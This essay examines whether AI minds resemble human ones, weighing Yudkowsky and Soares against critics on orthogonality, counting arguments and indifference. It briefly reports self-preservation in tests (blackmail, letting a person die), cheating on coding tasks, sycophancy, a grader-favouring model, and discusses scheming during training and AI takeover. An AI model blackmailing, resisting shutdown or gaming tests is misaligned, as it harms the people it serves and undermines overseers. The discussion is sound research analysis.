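Katja Grace suggests that people with nearly identical brains differ so much at chess largely because of small defects, an explanation Slate Star Codex discusses under the name "mutational load". Everyone carries harmful mutations, some more than others. Breaking a random part of a machine may make it work much worse, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to build, or that an engineer could quickly turn the broken version into the working one. If Grace is right, the history of chess is not evidence against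 the universality premise.

The human range looks small again by other measures. A comment in the LessWrong thread *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites 1935 work by David Wechsler, the psychologist who later devised widely used intelligence tests. He found that the best and worst of a thousand people often differed by only a factor of two or three on abilities with a natural unit, such as running. A factor of three could be easy or hard for an engineer to close, depending on the ability. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein is therefore small in anatomy and fairly small in Wechsler's ratios, but large when measured by chess programs, which took decades to cross the human range.

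We can also use chess ratings to check the relative premise for particular people. An average player has a rating of about 1,500. The best program of 2020 was 2,058 points above that, and no human could be more than 1,382 points away, so the average player was closer to every other human than to the program. But measured by results, Magnus Carlsen, who held the human record of 2,882, was closer to the program, at 676 points away, than to a beginner, at 2,082.

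AI has since crossed the human range much faster in some fields. In 2021, the best language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and during 2026 AI proved theorems that the best human mathematicians had failed to prove. AI went from the level of a struggling schoolchild to beyond any living expert in about five years, roughly a tenth of the time it took in chess.

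This supports Yudkowsky's claim less than it may seem to, because the claim is about how long the human range is relative to the rest of the line. If all AI progress speeds up, computers will cross the human range sooner even if it is long. Some people have compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a chimpanzee, and placed GPT-4, from 2023, above the village idiot. If that were right, the first stretch took about four years, and Yudkowsky's claim implies that AI should have reached Einstein's level within months. In mathematics, that took roughly three more years. By that measure, the human range was about as long as the stretch from chimpanzee to village idiot, though AI still crossed it quickly enough to surprise many forecasters.

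However, the comparison with a chimpanzee is not very meaningful, because GPT-2 could write a grammatical paragraph, which no chimpanzee can do, while a chimpanzee can find food and raise its young. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses a similar problem with the usual ranking of AI on a single line. A program that does one thing better than any human still appears below us on that line, because we can do many other things. If abilities don't rise together, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein depends on which ability we choose.

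We would learn little about empathy even from a perfect measure of ability. The village idiot may not understand how Einstein arrived at general relativity, but he could guess that Einstein would be upset by a death in the family. A machine with Einstein's ability in physics might have nothing corresponding to grief.

### Alien drives or human drives?

The evidence about motives is more disputed, partly because the same incidents seem to support opposite conclusions. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs have alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. They cite six kinds of misbehaviour that they think "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding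 tasks. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They conclude that the cases fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare in AI systems, as it is among people.

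Barnett and colleagues' description of the behaviour is hard to deny. An AI with alien motives might have been expected to have stranger goals than keeping its job. But they compare each incident with the whole of humanity, which includes Hitler, whereas the relative premise is about typical differences. A person who is a polite assistant one day and an admirer of Hitler the next, because somebody edited a paragraph of instructions, is not typical. The overall pattern of such a system's behaviour may therefore not be human, even if a person could have written each sentence it produces.

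The bigger difficulty is that developers train language models to imitate human text. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to explain why friendly chatbots don't reassure them. A system rewarded until it says it is friendly will say so whatever is going on inside it. Suppose a system with human-like motives would give a kind answer to some question 95% of the time, and a system with alien motives that had learned to imitate people would do so 90% of the time. By Bayes's rule, a kind answer then raises the odds of human-like motives by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. If human writing gave no guide to the right answer, and the alien system gave it only 10% of the time, the same answer would raise the odds by a factor of 9.5.

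The same reasoning weakens much of the evidence that chatbots are like us. The ultimatum game has been famous among economists since 1982, so language models have presumably been trained on many accounts of how people play it. A model that rejects a low offer may have something like a sense of fairness, or it may have learned how people respond to unfair offers in stories and experiments.

But the appeal to imitation also weakens the list of misbehaviour as evidence. Human writing has many stories about blackmail and about machines that kill to avoid being switched off, so a model that blackmails somebody in a test may be continuing a familiar kind of story. If Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss kind behaviour as imitation, they can't count unkind behaviour as evidence of what the model is like beneath the imitation.

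Barnett and colleagues object that anyone could use this kind of argument to dismiss any evidence about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and most of us don't take the second possibility seriously. Barnett and colleagues are right that a motive does not become likely just because the evidence fails to exclude it. But we trust the coworker partly because we know, from ourselves and many other people, what usually leads someone to bake for the office. That inference depends on the coworker being like us, and whether the AI is like us is what is in dispute.

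We learn more from tests when imitation alone would not produce the result. Human text contains no instructions for picking up a love of owls from a list of numbers. The changes that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 are also informative because they came from reinforcement learning. Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise when instructions had permitted cheating. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, agents that had seen a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that had seen the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only a hint that the label worked as permission, but a model could not have produced the difference merely by *saying* what a person would say.

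Yudkowsky and Soares also point to jailbreaks, inputs that people design to get around a model's training and that can make it behave very strangely. Barnett and colleagues don't say that this behaviour is human, but they reply that it tells us little about the future, because there is no reason to expect an adversary to choose a superintelligent AI's inputs. However, a situation can be unfamiliar without an adversary. The pictures of cats with elephant skin weren't designed to attack any particular network, yet people and networks that agreed about almost every ordinary photograph still made mistakes on different pictures.

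## What does relative similarity establish on its own?

Four conclusions about AI still hold without the universality premise. The relative premise is enough to show two of them, that our own reactions are a poor guide to an unknown AI and that hopeful and fearful guesses based on those reactions are both unreliable. The other two are that claims about every possible AI are unsafe and that minds with goals no human has are possible. Support for these two doesn't depend on how alike people are.

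### What is your own reaction worth?

The conclusion about our reactions comes from a short argument:

- Your own reaction is good evidence about another mind only if the two of you are likely to be close on the trait in question.
- You are likely to be close to another person, but an unknown AI may be far from both of you.
- So your own reaction is much weaker evidence about the AI than about the person.

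To see how much weaker, we can extend the earlier calculation about predicting a stranger's reaction to an insult. Suppose your uncertainty about the human average is 3 and the human spread is 1. Your uncertainty about the stranger is then √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. If you give your own reaction the best weight, this falls to 1.4. Suppose also that AIs differ from the human average by an unknown amount, with an uncertainty of 10, and that their spread is 1. Your uncertainty about an AI is then √(3² + 10² + 1²), or about 10.5, and using your own reaction reduces it only to 10.1. You can learn about the human average from your own reaction, but most of your uncertainty about the AI is about how far it is from that average.

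A large difference between AIs and people doesn't prevent you from predicting an AI if you know the size of the difference. If AIs were always exactly 10 points calmer than people, you could imagine your own reaction and adjust it by 10 points. The relevant comparison set is therefore the range of minds this AI might have, given what you know about it. Someone who knows only that it is an AI has to allow for a wide range, while someone who has studied its design and watched it for a year may have narrowed the range considerably. So the relative premise may hold for the first person but not the second, even though they are predicting the same AI.

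### Two to the trillionth power

Yudkowsky's warning about claims that all AIs will do something, or that none will, has different premises:

- There are an enormous number of possible minds.
- A single exception makes a claim about all of them false.
- So we shouldn't believe such a claim without a special reason.

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* considers only minds that fit into a trillion bits, so that the number of possible minds is definite. A bit is a choice between 0 and 1, so three bits give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 descriptions, and each further bit doubles the number. A trillion bits, about as much as a basic phone can store, give two to the trillionth power descriptions, a number with about 301 billion digits. Each description is another possible counterexample to a claim about every mind, and another possible example for a claim about at least one mind.

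Most of these strings of bits presumably don't describe a mind. But even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ did, the number of minds would still have about 301 billion digits, only about a thousand fewer than the number of strings.

The word "chances" is more of a problem. Among so many possible minds, an exception would be almost certain if each mind had even a tiny, independent chance of being one. But some properties follow from what a program is, so they have no exceptions however many minds we count. For example, no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The number of possible minds is therefore a reason to doubt a universal claim only until somebody produces a good argument for it.

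Yudkowsky's next post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, argues that no moral principle is so convincing that any AI would have to accept it. This argument does not depend on counting. Suppose a mind accepts some principle, and one of its transistors outputs +3 volts when it does. We could build an almost identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so that this mind rejects the principle. An argument's effect on a mind therefore depends on how that mind works, however good the argument is.

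Neither argument compares humans with anything, so both would hold even if human minds varied as widely as all possible minds do. But a claim about the minds people will build can be fairly safe. For example, "Every AI assistant that a large company sells next year will be able to answer in English" covers relatively few systems, and their makers all want them to answer in English.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later version of the argument with a billion hypothetical yes-or-no design choices, allows claims about what *most* minds are like. It adds that if most minds have a property we dislike, we may still be able to find an unusual design without it. So the argument counts against being certain either that every possible AI would be dangerous or that every sufficiently intelligent AI would be kind.

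### Goals that no human has

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If so, a brilliant AI could care only about counting sand. The argument for this is also short:

- Intelligence, in the relevant sense, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
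- That skill can serve more or less any end.
- So a highly intelligent mind could have a final goal that no human has.

The relative premise can't establish this conclusion without circular reasoning. To say that human motives form a small cluster among the motives of all possible minds, we must already believe that minds with very different motives are possible.

Bostrom defends the thesis separately. He considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He argues that an agent might be moved by what is right but have a stronger desire for something else, or might plan superbly without acquiring the beliefs that would move it. He also argues that a preference may be irrational without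 making the agent a bad planner, and borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on a Wednesday.

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis. He thinks the literal thesis is false, because an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material. But he argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal. Suppose we had an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. We could connect it to an ordinary AI with whatever goal we liked, which would ask the oracle about each option and choose the one that best served its goal. Together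 they would be a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who denies the narrower thesis must also deny that such an oracle is possible.

Another of Armstrong's arguments starts from human diversity. People have been saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and he thinks we could build an AI with any goal a human has had, then push that goal further. He calls the space of human motives "vast", while Bostrom calls human minds a tight cluster. They are using different scales, but Armstrong's argument gets stronger the more people differ, so psychic unity can't be one of its premises.

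*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) replies that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. Heylighen also argues that intelligence could not work without values, because any real situation offers far too many possibilities to evaluate and a mind needs values to pick out the relevant ones. He may be right that a planner needs some way to ignore most of the world, but it doesn't follow that it has to be a human way. A model that has absorbed human values can also act against them, as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code.

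*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from 2026, makes a more limited objection. It accepts that strange goals are logically possible but predicts that competition will favour agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open. This competition would narrow the range of goals without making them human.

Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong claims to have shown what real AIs will want. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be possible without being easy to build. Armstrong expects the first human-level AIs to come from particular teams, whose methods will probably aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. He thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from what is possible to a forecast that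 we should *expect* almost no relationship between an AI's intelligence and its motives. That forecast needs evidence about how people build AIs.

### Vengeful machines and grateful ones

If your own reaction is weak evidence about an unknown AI, a pleasant reaction is no better evidence than an unpleasant one. One person expects a superintelligence to be grateful to its makers because that person would be grateful in its place. Another expects it to hate them for making it work for nothing. Both have put themselves in the machine's place, so the relative premise weakens both predictions, for the same comparison set as before.

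Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of their online supplement. They reject the claim that AIs will resent working hard without pay and therefore turn on humanity, even though it would support their own conclusion that AI is likely to wipe us out. They argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that makes humans vengeful or concerned with fairness.

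Researchers can investigate this question by overworking an AI. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Nguyen and Hall ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to Fortune's *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*, they varied the tone of the agents' managers and how equal the rewards were, among other conditions. Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026) reports that the agents' attitudes didn't differ much with how the researchers treated or paid them. But in the tweets and opinion pieces the agents wrote after their work, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most distinguished those given grinding work from those given light work. One Gemini agent left a note telling a future worker to remember "the feeling of having no voice".

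Someone who imagined doing the agents' job might have predicted the complaints about drudgery, but would probably have predicted complaints about pay too. The complaints may also show only that the models can imitate how overworked people write. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) describes a similar case on a social network for AI agents, where one agent compared its safety training to a lobotomy and another offered solidarity from a union that demanded the "Right to Idle". Posts like these are evidence from observing AI systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares object only to assuming human-like emotions "without further argument". But the posts don't establish that anything in the model is resentful, let alone that it would take revenge.

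### Is anthropomorphism outlawed?

That wording is milder than Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that the enormous space of possible minds "outlaws" anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning. The 2008 statement is correct about people who expect AI to have human properties without separate evidence for them, but it is too strong if it also covers people who have such evidence.

Suppose you think an unknown AI has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reacting to insults as people do, because few of the minds it might have would react that way. You then learn something about its construction that is 10,000 times as likely if it reacts that way as if it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, the odds rise from about 1:1,000 to about 10:1. A large space of possible minds can be a reason to start with low odds, but later evidence can still raise them unless the starting probability is zero, and the relative premise gives us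 no reason to start at zero.

Yudkowsky's example of Thor helps to explain what kind of evidence would be enough to attribute human-like motives to an AI. Nothing could have put the machinery of anger into a thundercloud, whereas human evolution and development put it into other people, and a scan would put it into a scanned brain. Anyone who thinks an AI has human-like motives should therefore be able to name a process that could have given it them.

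In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe such a process and recommend anthropomorphic reasoning because of it. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to model the people and fictional characters in that text. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The authors think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network itself, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a novel.

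They support this with evidence that training a model on one thing can change its behavior in seemingly unrelated ways. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The bird names and the number of states have little to do with each other except that the same sort of person would use those names and believe that number. There is also evidence from inside the networks. When researchers artificially strengthen a pattern of activity that accompanies sarcasm in human text, the Assistant becomes sarcastic. This is better evidence than a human-sounding answer, because it shows that the model uses some of the same internal machinery for the Assistant as for the people in its training text.

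Analogies with people can also suggest ideas to test. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues for alternatives to human-based assumptions, but credits those assumptions with useful methods such as chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its steps before it answers. Researchers could test whether this human habit helped a model rather than assume it would.

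Giving up the assumption that an AI will be human-like does not justify assuming that it will be mechanical. The chess champion Garry Kasparov said in 1989 that a machine would never beat him, because he thought good chess needed imagination and intuition. In 1996 the computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and a year later it won their match. It found its moves by searching through huge numbers of positions, with no love of chess or desire to be champion. Kasparov was wrong to assume that a machine would play mechanically, but he would also have been wrong to infer a human-like mind from the human-like move.

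### What can replace self-projection?

Bostrom describes three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives, one of which is to rely on its designers. If they can give it a goal that it will stably pursue, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If we also know who will build it and what they want, we may know something about its behaviour before it exists. This method depends on the designers' ability to instil the goal they intend, and training can produce motives they did not choose. For example, the late version of o3 sided with its grader over what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted.

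Another is to look for *convergent instrumental reasons*, which are reasons to do things that help with almost any final goal. An agent that wants to achieve something in the future usually has reason to keep existing, keep the same goal and acquire resources. It doesn't need human feelings to have these reasons. Bostrom points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a "drive" to fill in their tax returns, although most of them have good reason to do it. This answers Heylighen's argument that language models have no innate urge to preserve themselves, but not his claim that their goals come only from users' prompts, because an agent without lasting goals would have much less reason to protect itself.

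Self-projection and instrumental reasoning can both lead us to expect that an AI will resist deletion, but they lead to different expectations about copies and goal changes. Most people would dread deletion even if a perfect copy of them carried on. An AI with only instrumental reasons to survive need not mind deletion if its copy pursued the same goal. But it would usually have a strong reason to resist a change to its final goals, whereas people often accept changes to theirs. In Bostrom's example, someone decides to have a child and expects to value the child for its own sake, although they may not even like children yet.

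Instrumental reasons depend on circumstances, and we can rarely use them to predict exactly what an agent will do. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. An AI with reliable expert advice might similarly have little reason to make itself more intelligent. A superintelligence might also pursue a predictable aim by means that no human would think of.

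### Does human writing count as inheritance?

Bostrom's remaining route to predicting an AI is inheritance, in which the AI gets its motives from a human "template", as an accurate copy of someone's brain might. Training on human text does not fit this definition, because text records what people chose to write down, and a language model learns from millions of people at once, along with fictional characters. But inheritance makes an AI predictable because it carries human motives into the machine, and training on text might also do that to some extent.

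In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether learning from people makes an AI more likely to value what people value. They answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare it to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare. The monkeys are astronomically more likely to succeed, but they still have practically no chance. They think caring about people in exactly the right way is a similarly small target.

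The monkeys are a poor model of learning because they have never seen *Hamlet*, whereas a language model that has read it often enough can recite it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that knowing what kindness is doesn't make anyone kind. But their standard is also much higher than prediction requires, because they are asking whether we could safely give a superintelligence great power, and even a small error in its values might then be disastrous. We need only be roughly right about an assistant to predict how it will answer a rude customer. So training on human text might make an AI much easier to predict and still do little to make a superintelligence safe.

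Human text can also pass on human ideas about machines. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about not revealing its "secret goal", it continued that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a cliché of human stories about dangerous AI, and the model probably produced a goal that would suit an AI in such a story. Its answer is therefore poor evidence of an alien mind.

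Marks and colleagues leave open whether predicting an AI's behavior requires understanding anything beyond the Assistant character. On one view, the network is like a computer running a simulation, with no aims beyond working out what the character would plausibly do. If so, asking what a conscientious assistant would do will often predict the AI's behavior correctly. On another view, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. The same question might then give correct predictions in thousands of ordinary conversations but fail when playing the Assistant no longer serves those aims.

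## Does it follow that AI will be indifferent to people?

If a network does have aims of its own behind the Assistant character, Yudkowsky and Soares expect those aims to involve neither hatred of people nor care for them. They expect an advanced AI to harm people as a side effect of pursuing something else. This prediction of indifference is much more specific than a warning that our intuitions about AI are unreliable, and its wording has become stronger over the years.

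### From "made out of atoms" to "much more likely"

The most famous version is in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He wrote that the AI feels neither hatred nor love towards people, and that the danger lies elsewhere: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an "unFriendly" AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system using molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Such an AI would kill us unless it took the effect on people into account. This explains how an AI could destroy people it has nothing against, but not how likely anyone is to build one. Yudkowsky also tells readers not to ask what "AIs" in general will want, and to look for a particular design that they have good grounds to think beneficial.

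By December 2008 Yudkowsky was making a forecast in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions he deliberately didn't justify. His "default case" is an unfriendly AI built by researchers with shallow insights. It improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift in the process. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes won't affect its values, which then stay fixed forever. This forecast is about how people will build AI and what will happen to it afterwards, and we can't derive either from a map of possible minds.

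Yudkowsky later asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument he denied. One step was that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't need to hate you to hurt you, because leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". This is easy to accept because it means only that niceness isn't guaranteed. AIs could still be nice, just as bridges can be safe enough to drive over without being automatically safe.

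The 2025 claim is much stronger. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advanced AI will work neither like a person nor like a stereotypical machine, and is "much more likely to be indifferent" to us. It would know exactly what its operators meant but not care. The book goes further, calling an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote.

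The relative premise isn't enough to justify moving from "not automatically nice" to "vanishingly unlikely". Even if AIs *could* be very different from us, we would still need to know what kind of AIs training will produce. An AI could also be very different from us without being indifferent to us. Yudkowsky has always hoped for an AI that is very unlike a person but still protects people. In a comment under one of his posts, he called human sympathy only one way of being friendly, and not even the most reliable. So the indifference prediction needs a further premise, and its defenders have offered several.

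### Is indifference just the denial of a narrow guess?

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, another post from December 2008, Yudkowsky suggests a way to make predictions from very little evidence. He tells of a man who, when a reporter asked about his chances in a new lottery, said "Fifty-fifty," because either he would win or he wouldn't. The man treated the two outcomes as equally likely, although only one combination of numbers would win and millions would lose. To someone who reasons this way, "You won't win" sounds like a bold claim, but it only denies something very unlikely. Yudkowsky calls such a claim an *antiprediction*.

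Yudkowsky's other example is television aliens, which tend to have two arms, two legs and a sense of humour. He thinks that when we say real aliens won't have a sense of humour, we are only declining to guess that they fall in the small part of mind design space that contains humour. People instead hear a specific claim about a missing trait.

The post doesn't apply this idea to indifference, but someone easily could. Although "The AI won't care about us" sounds like an accusation of coldness, as an antiprediction it means only that the AI will fall outside the small region where minds care about people.

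The lottery example works because we know how the machine draws the balls and that it favours none of them. We have no such knowledge about minds. Carl Shulman replied under the post that useful traits may turn up in many different minds, so it wouldn't be unreasonable to expect humour in aliens, given that humans have it. He noted that rhyme, which seems like a human quirk, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound alike. Someone answered that humour would help only some evolved minds, and that a solitary creature would have little use for it. Both were discussing what produces humour, which is the right question, and the size of mind design space doesn't help answer it.

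Indifference is also a specific prediction about how an AI will regard people. An AI could instead protect people, resent them, obey them, want their approval, collect them or try to improve them. It is a safe antiprediction that an unknown AI won't care about people in exactly the way we would choose. The claim that it won't care about anything to do with people is different, because it rules out all of these other attitudes too.

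### Do bad goals outnumber good ones?

A counting argument infers that a trained AI's goals will probably have some property because most possible goals have it. The best-known attack on such arguments is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). It criticizes a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Carlsmith had argued that many different goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific ones would make its good behavior sincere, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

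Belrose and Pope respond with a parody. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the network could get all 992 right and still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the rest. Almost every function that fits the training problems gets nearly all the others wrong. By counting, we should expect the network to fail on new problems, yet networks trained like this learn to solve problems they have not seen.

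Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some of the bad networks by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else, and they were often close neighbours of the good ones. Ordinary training could have produced them but didn't.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The name has nothing to do with indifferent AIs. The rule gives different answers depending on how we list the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random straight line from one point on the edge to another. How likely is the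 line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two end points at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4.

None of these is the correct answer until someone specifies how the line was drawn. Similarly, we can't say what a "random" AI would want until we know what process makes it.

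Several people answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that training adjusts a network's internal settings rather than choosing among functions, and that many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that all programs are 100 bits long. If a general rule for addition takes 40 bits, the other 60 can be anything, so 2⁶⁰ programs add correctly. If storing the training answers in a table takes 90 bits, only 10 are free, so there are 2¹⁰ programs of that kind, whatever they do with new problems. The programs that use the general rule outnumber those that use a table by about a quadrillion to one. Counting programs therefore leads to the correct prediction that networks will generalise, so the parody fails against anyone who counts this way.

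Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that a count of programs does not also favour an AI that cares about us. If a program contains the words "the goal is" followed by arbitrary bits, very few strings of bits would spell out "helpfulness". And if the AI is clever enough to know that it is in training, every goal gives it a reason to do well there, because doing well lets it survive to pursue that goal later. The developers could then learn nothing from high scores about what the AI wants.

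This is a better argument than the one Belrose and Pope parodied, but it assumes more, namely that the AI has a goal separate from the rest of its machinery and understands its situation before training has settled what that goal is. Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if we have other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

Belrose and Pope also deny that AIs will have a separate "goal slot". Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from parts that could serve any purpose. In their view, "goal" is a name we give to a pattern of behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. As long as the dots are flies, the frog eats equally well either way. Belrose and Pope think there is no hidden fact about what the frog really wants, and that training only has to produce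 a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

That is reassuring about situations like those in training. But the frog may go hungry in a tank with moving black pellets, whichever description we prefer. The indifference prediction is about an AI that has gained far more power over people than it had in training, so the worry can still be valid even if there is no goal slot.

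One commenter cited an experiment that shows how much the training examples matter. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of to get the coin. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the problem went away. The commenter thought this counted against the idea that you never get what you train for, since countless strange rules would also have fitted the new levels. But somebody first had to notice that "go right" and "get the coin" were different.

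In a similar exchange, a commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* granted that there are many ways to set up the count but thought friendly goals would be rare in almost all of them. The author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet intelligent animals commonly have legs, because natural selection favours them. We don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process that favours sparing people. The commenter also thought that nearly all the work lies in finding out how the details of training change the odds, so the two disagreed less than it first seemed.

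In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case for doom to creationist arguments that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random. The proteins we use to see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. AI developers also start from what they have, mostly human data and earlier AI systems.

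This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers choose minds at random. But natural selection finds working proteins because organisms with broken ones leave fewer descendants. For the analogy to hold, training would have to penalise AIs that don't care about people, and it can penalise only what shows up in their behaviour. Gyges accepts that incautious developers could still cause a disaster, but objects to the claim that they are bound to.

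### What if care has twenty parts?

The number of features an AI's motives must get right matters much less if training makes each one likely. Suppose an AI cares about people in the way we need only if 20 features of its motives are right. For instance, it must care about real people and not just pictures of them, and it must mind if they die. If a coin flip settles each feature, the chance of getting all 20 is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If training gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and at 99% it rises to 82%.

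The number of possible combinations is the same in all three cases, so someone who knows only that there are about a million combinations, and that one of them is good, can't tell whether the chance of success is negligible or better than four in five. But a 36% chance of success would be terrible for a technology that could kill everyone, even though training nearly always gets any particular feature right.

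These figures assume that the features succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on one cause that is present 95% of the time, they will all be right 95% of the time. But if every attempt gets exactly one of the 20 features wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one, each is still right 95% of the time and the AI never gets all 20. So a 95% success rate for each feature is compatible with any chance from 0 to 95% of getting them all right.

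Barnett and colleagues expect developers to improve such rates by trial and error, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They argue that, for a long period, AIs will be able to resist control in some circumstances but not to take over the world. They compare this to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whatever developers learn in that period must still work once an AI *could* succeed in killing us. This reply is strongest for features that have no effect until then, because earlier testing would show developers nothing to correct.

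### Does care need machinery that AIs lack?

If all the features of care depend on one cause, it matters a lot whether AIs have it. Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that they won't have it by default. You can have what he calls empathy, which is predicting another mind by making your own behave like it, without having sympathy, which is smiling when others smile and hurting when they hurt.

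He presents his account of how humans acquired sympathy as speculation. Our ancestors already used empathy to predict one another. A parent who also winced when a child winced would help that child in many situations, without needing any concept of what the child wanted. Natural selection works through small changes, and this was a small change to the mirroring brains already did. Sympathy then extended to allies, since people who share their friends' feelings tend to keep their friends.

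An AI need not take even the first step, because it could run a separate model of a human, as we might model a car engine, without putting itself into a similar state. An AI that wanted only paperclips would treat people as machines to be manipulated. It might smile at us, but only because smiling got us to do what it wanted. *A Primer On Risks From AI* draws the same conclusion from evolution, arguing that altruism came from millions of years of competition among our ancestors and is therefore very unlikely to arise by itself in a designed machine.

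This argument doesn't need a universal human nature. It would work even if only half of all people had the machinery for sympathy, as long as AIs had none of it. Unlike counting, it also gives a reason to expect a particular trait to be missing.

The weak point is the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, a paperclip maximiser that has an explicit goal and keeps its models of people apart from its own motives. A language model learns to predict what people write, and then the same network produces the Assistant's behaviour. This is closer to how humans work, since we use one brain both to model other people and to act. The sarcasm experiment that Marks and colleagues describe suggests that the machinery for modelling people overlaps with the machinery for acting. If so, the step from predicting kindness to acting kindly might be as short for a language model as Yudkowsky says it was for our ancestors.

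Pope thinks human data supplies much of what is missing. Yudkowsky had said the hard problem is to make an AI duplicate a strawberry down to its cells and do nothing else. Pope replies that nobody could raise a child to want only that, either. In deep learning, developers can generally instil a tendency more easily when they have more examples of it. They have practically no examples of people who live to duplicate strawberries, but a great many examples of people acting on ordinary human values.

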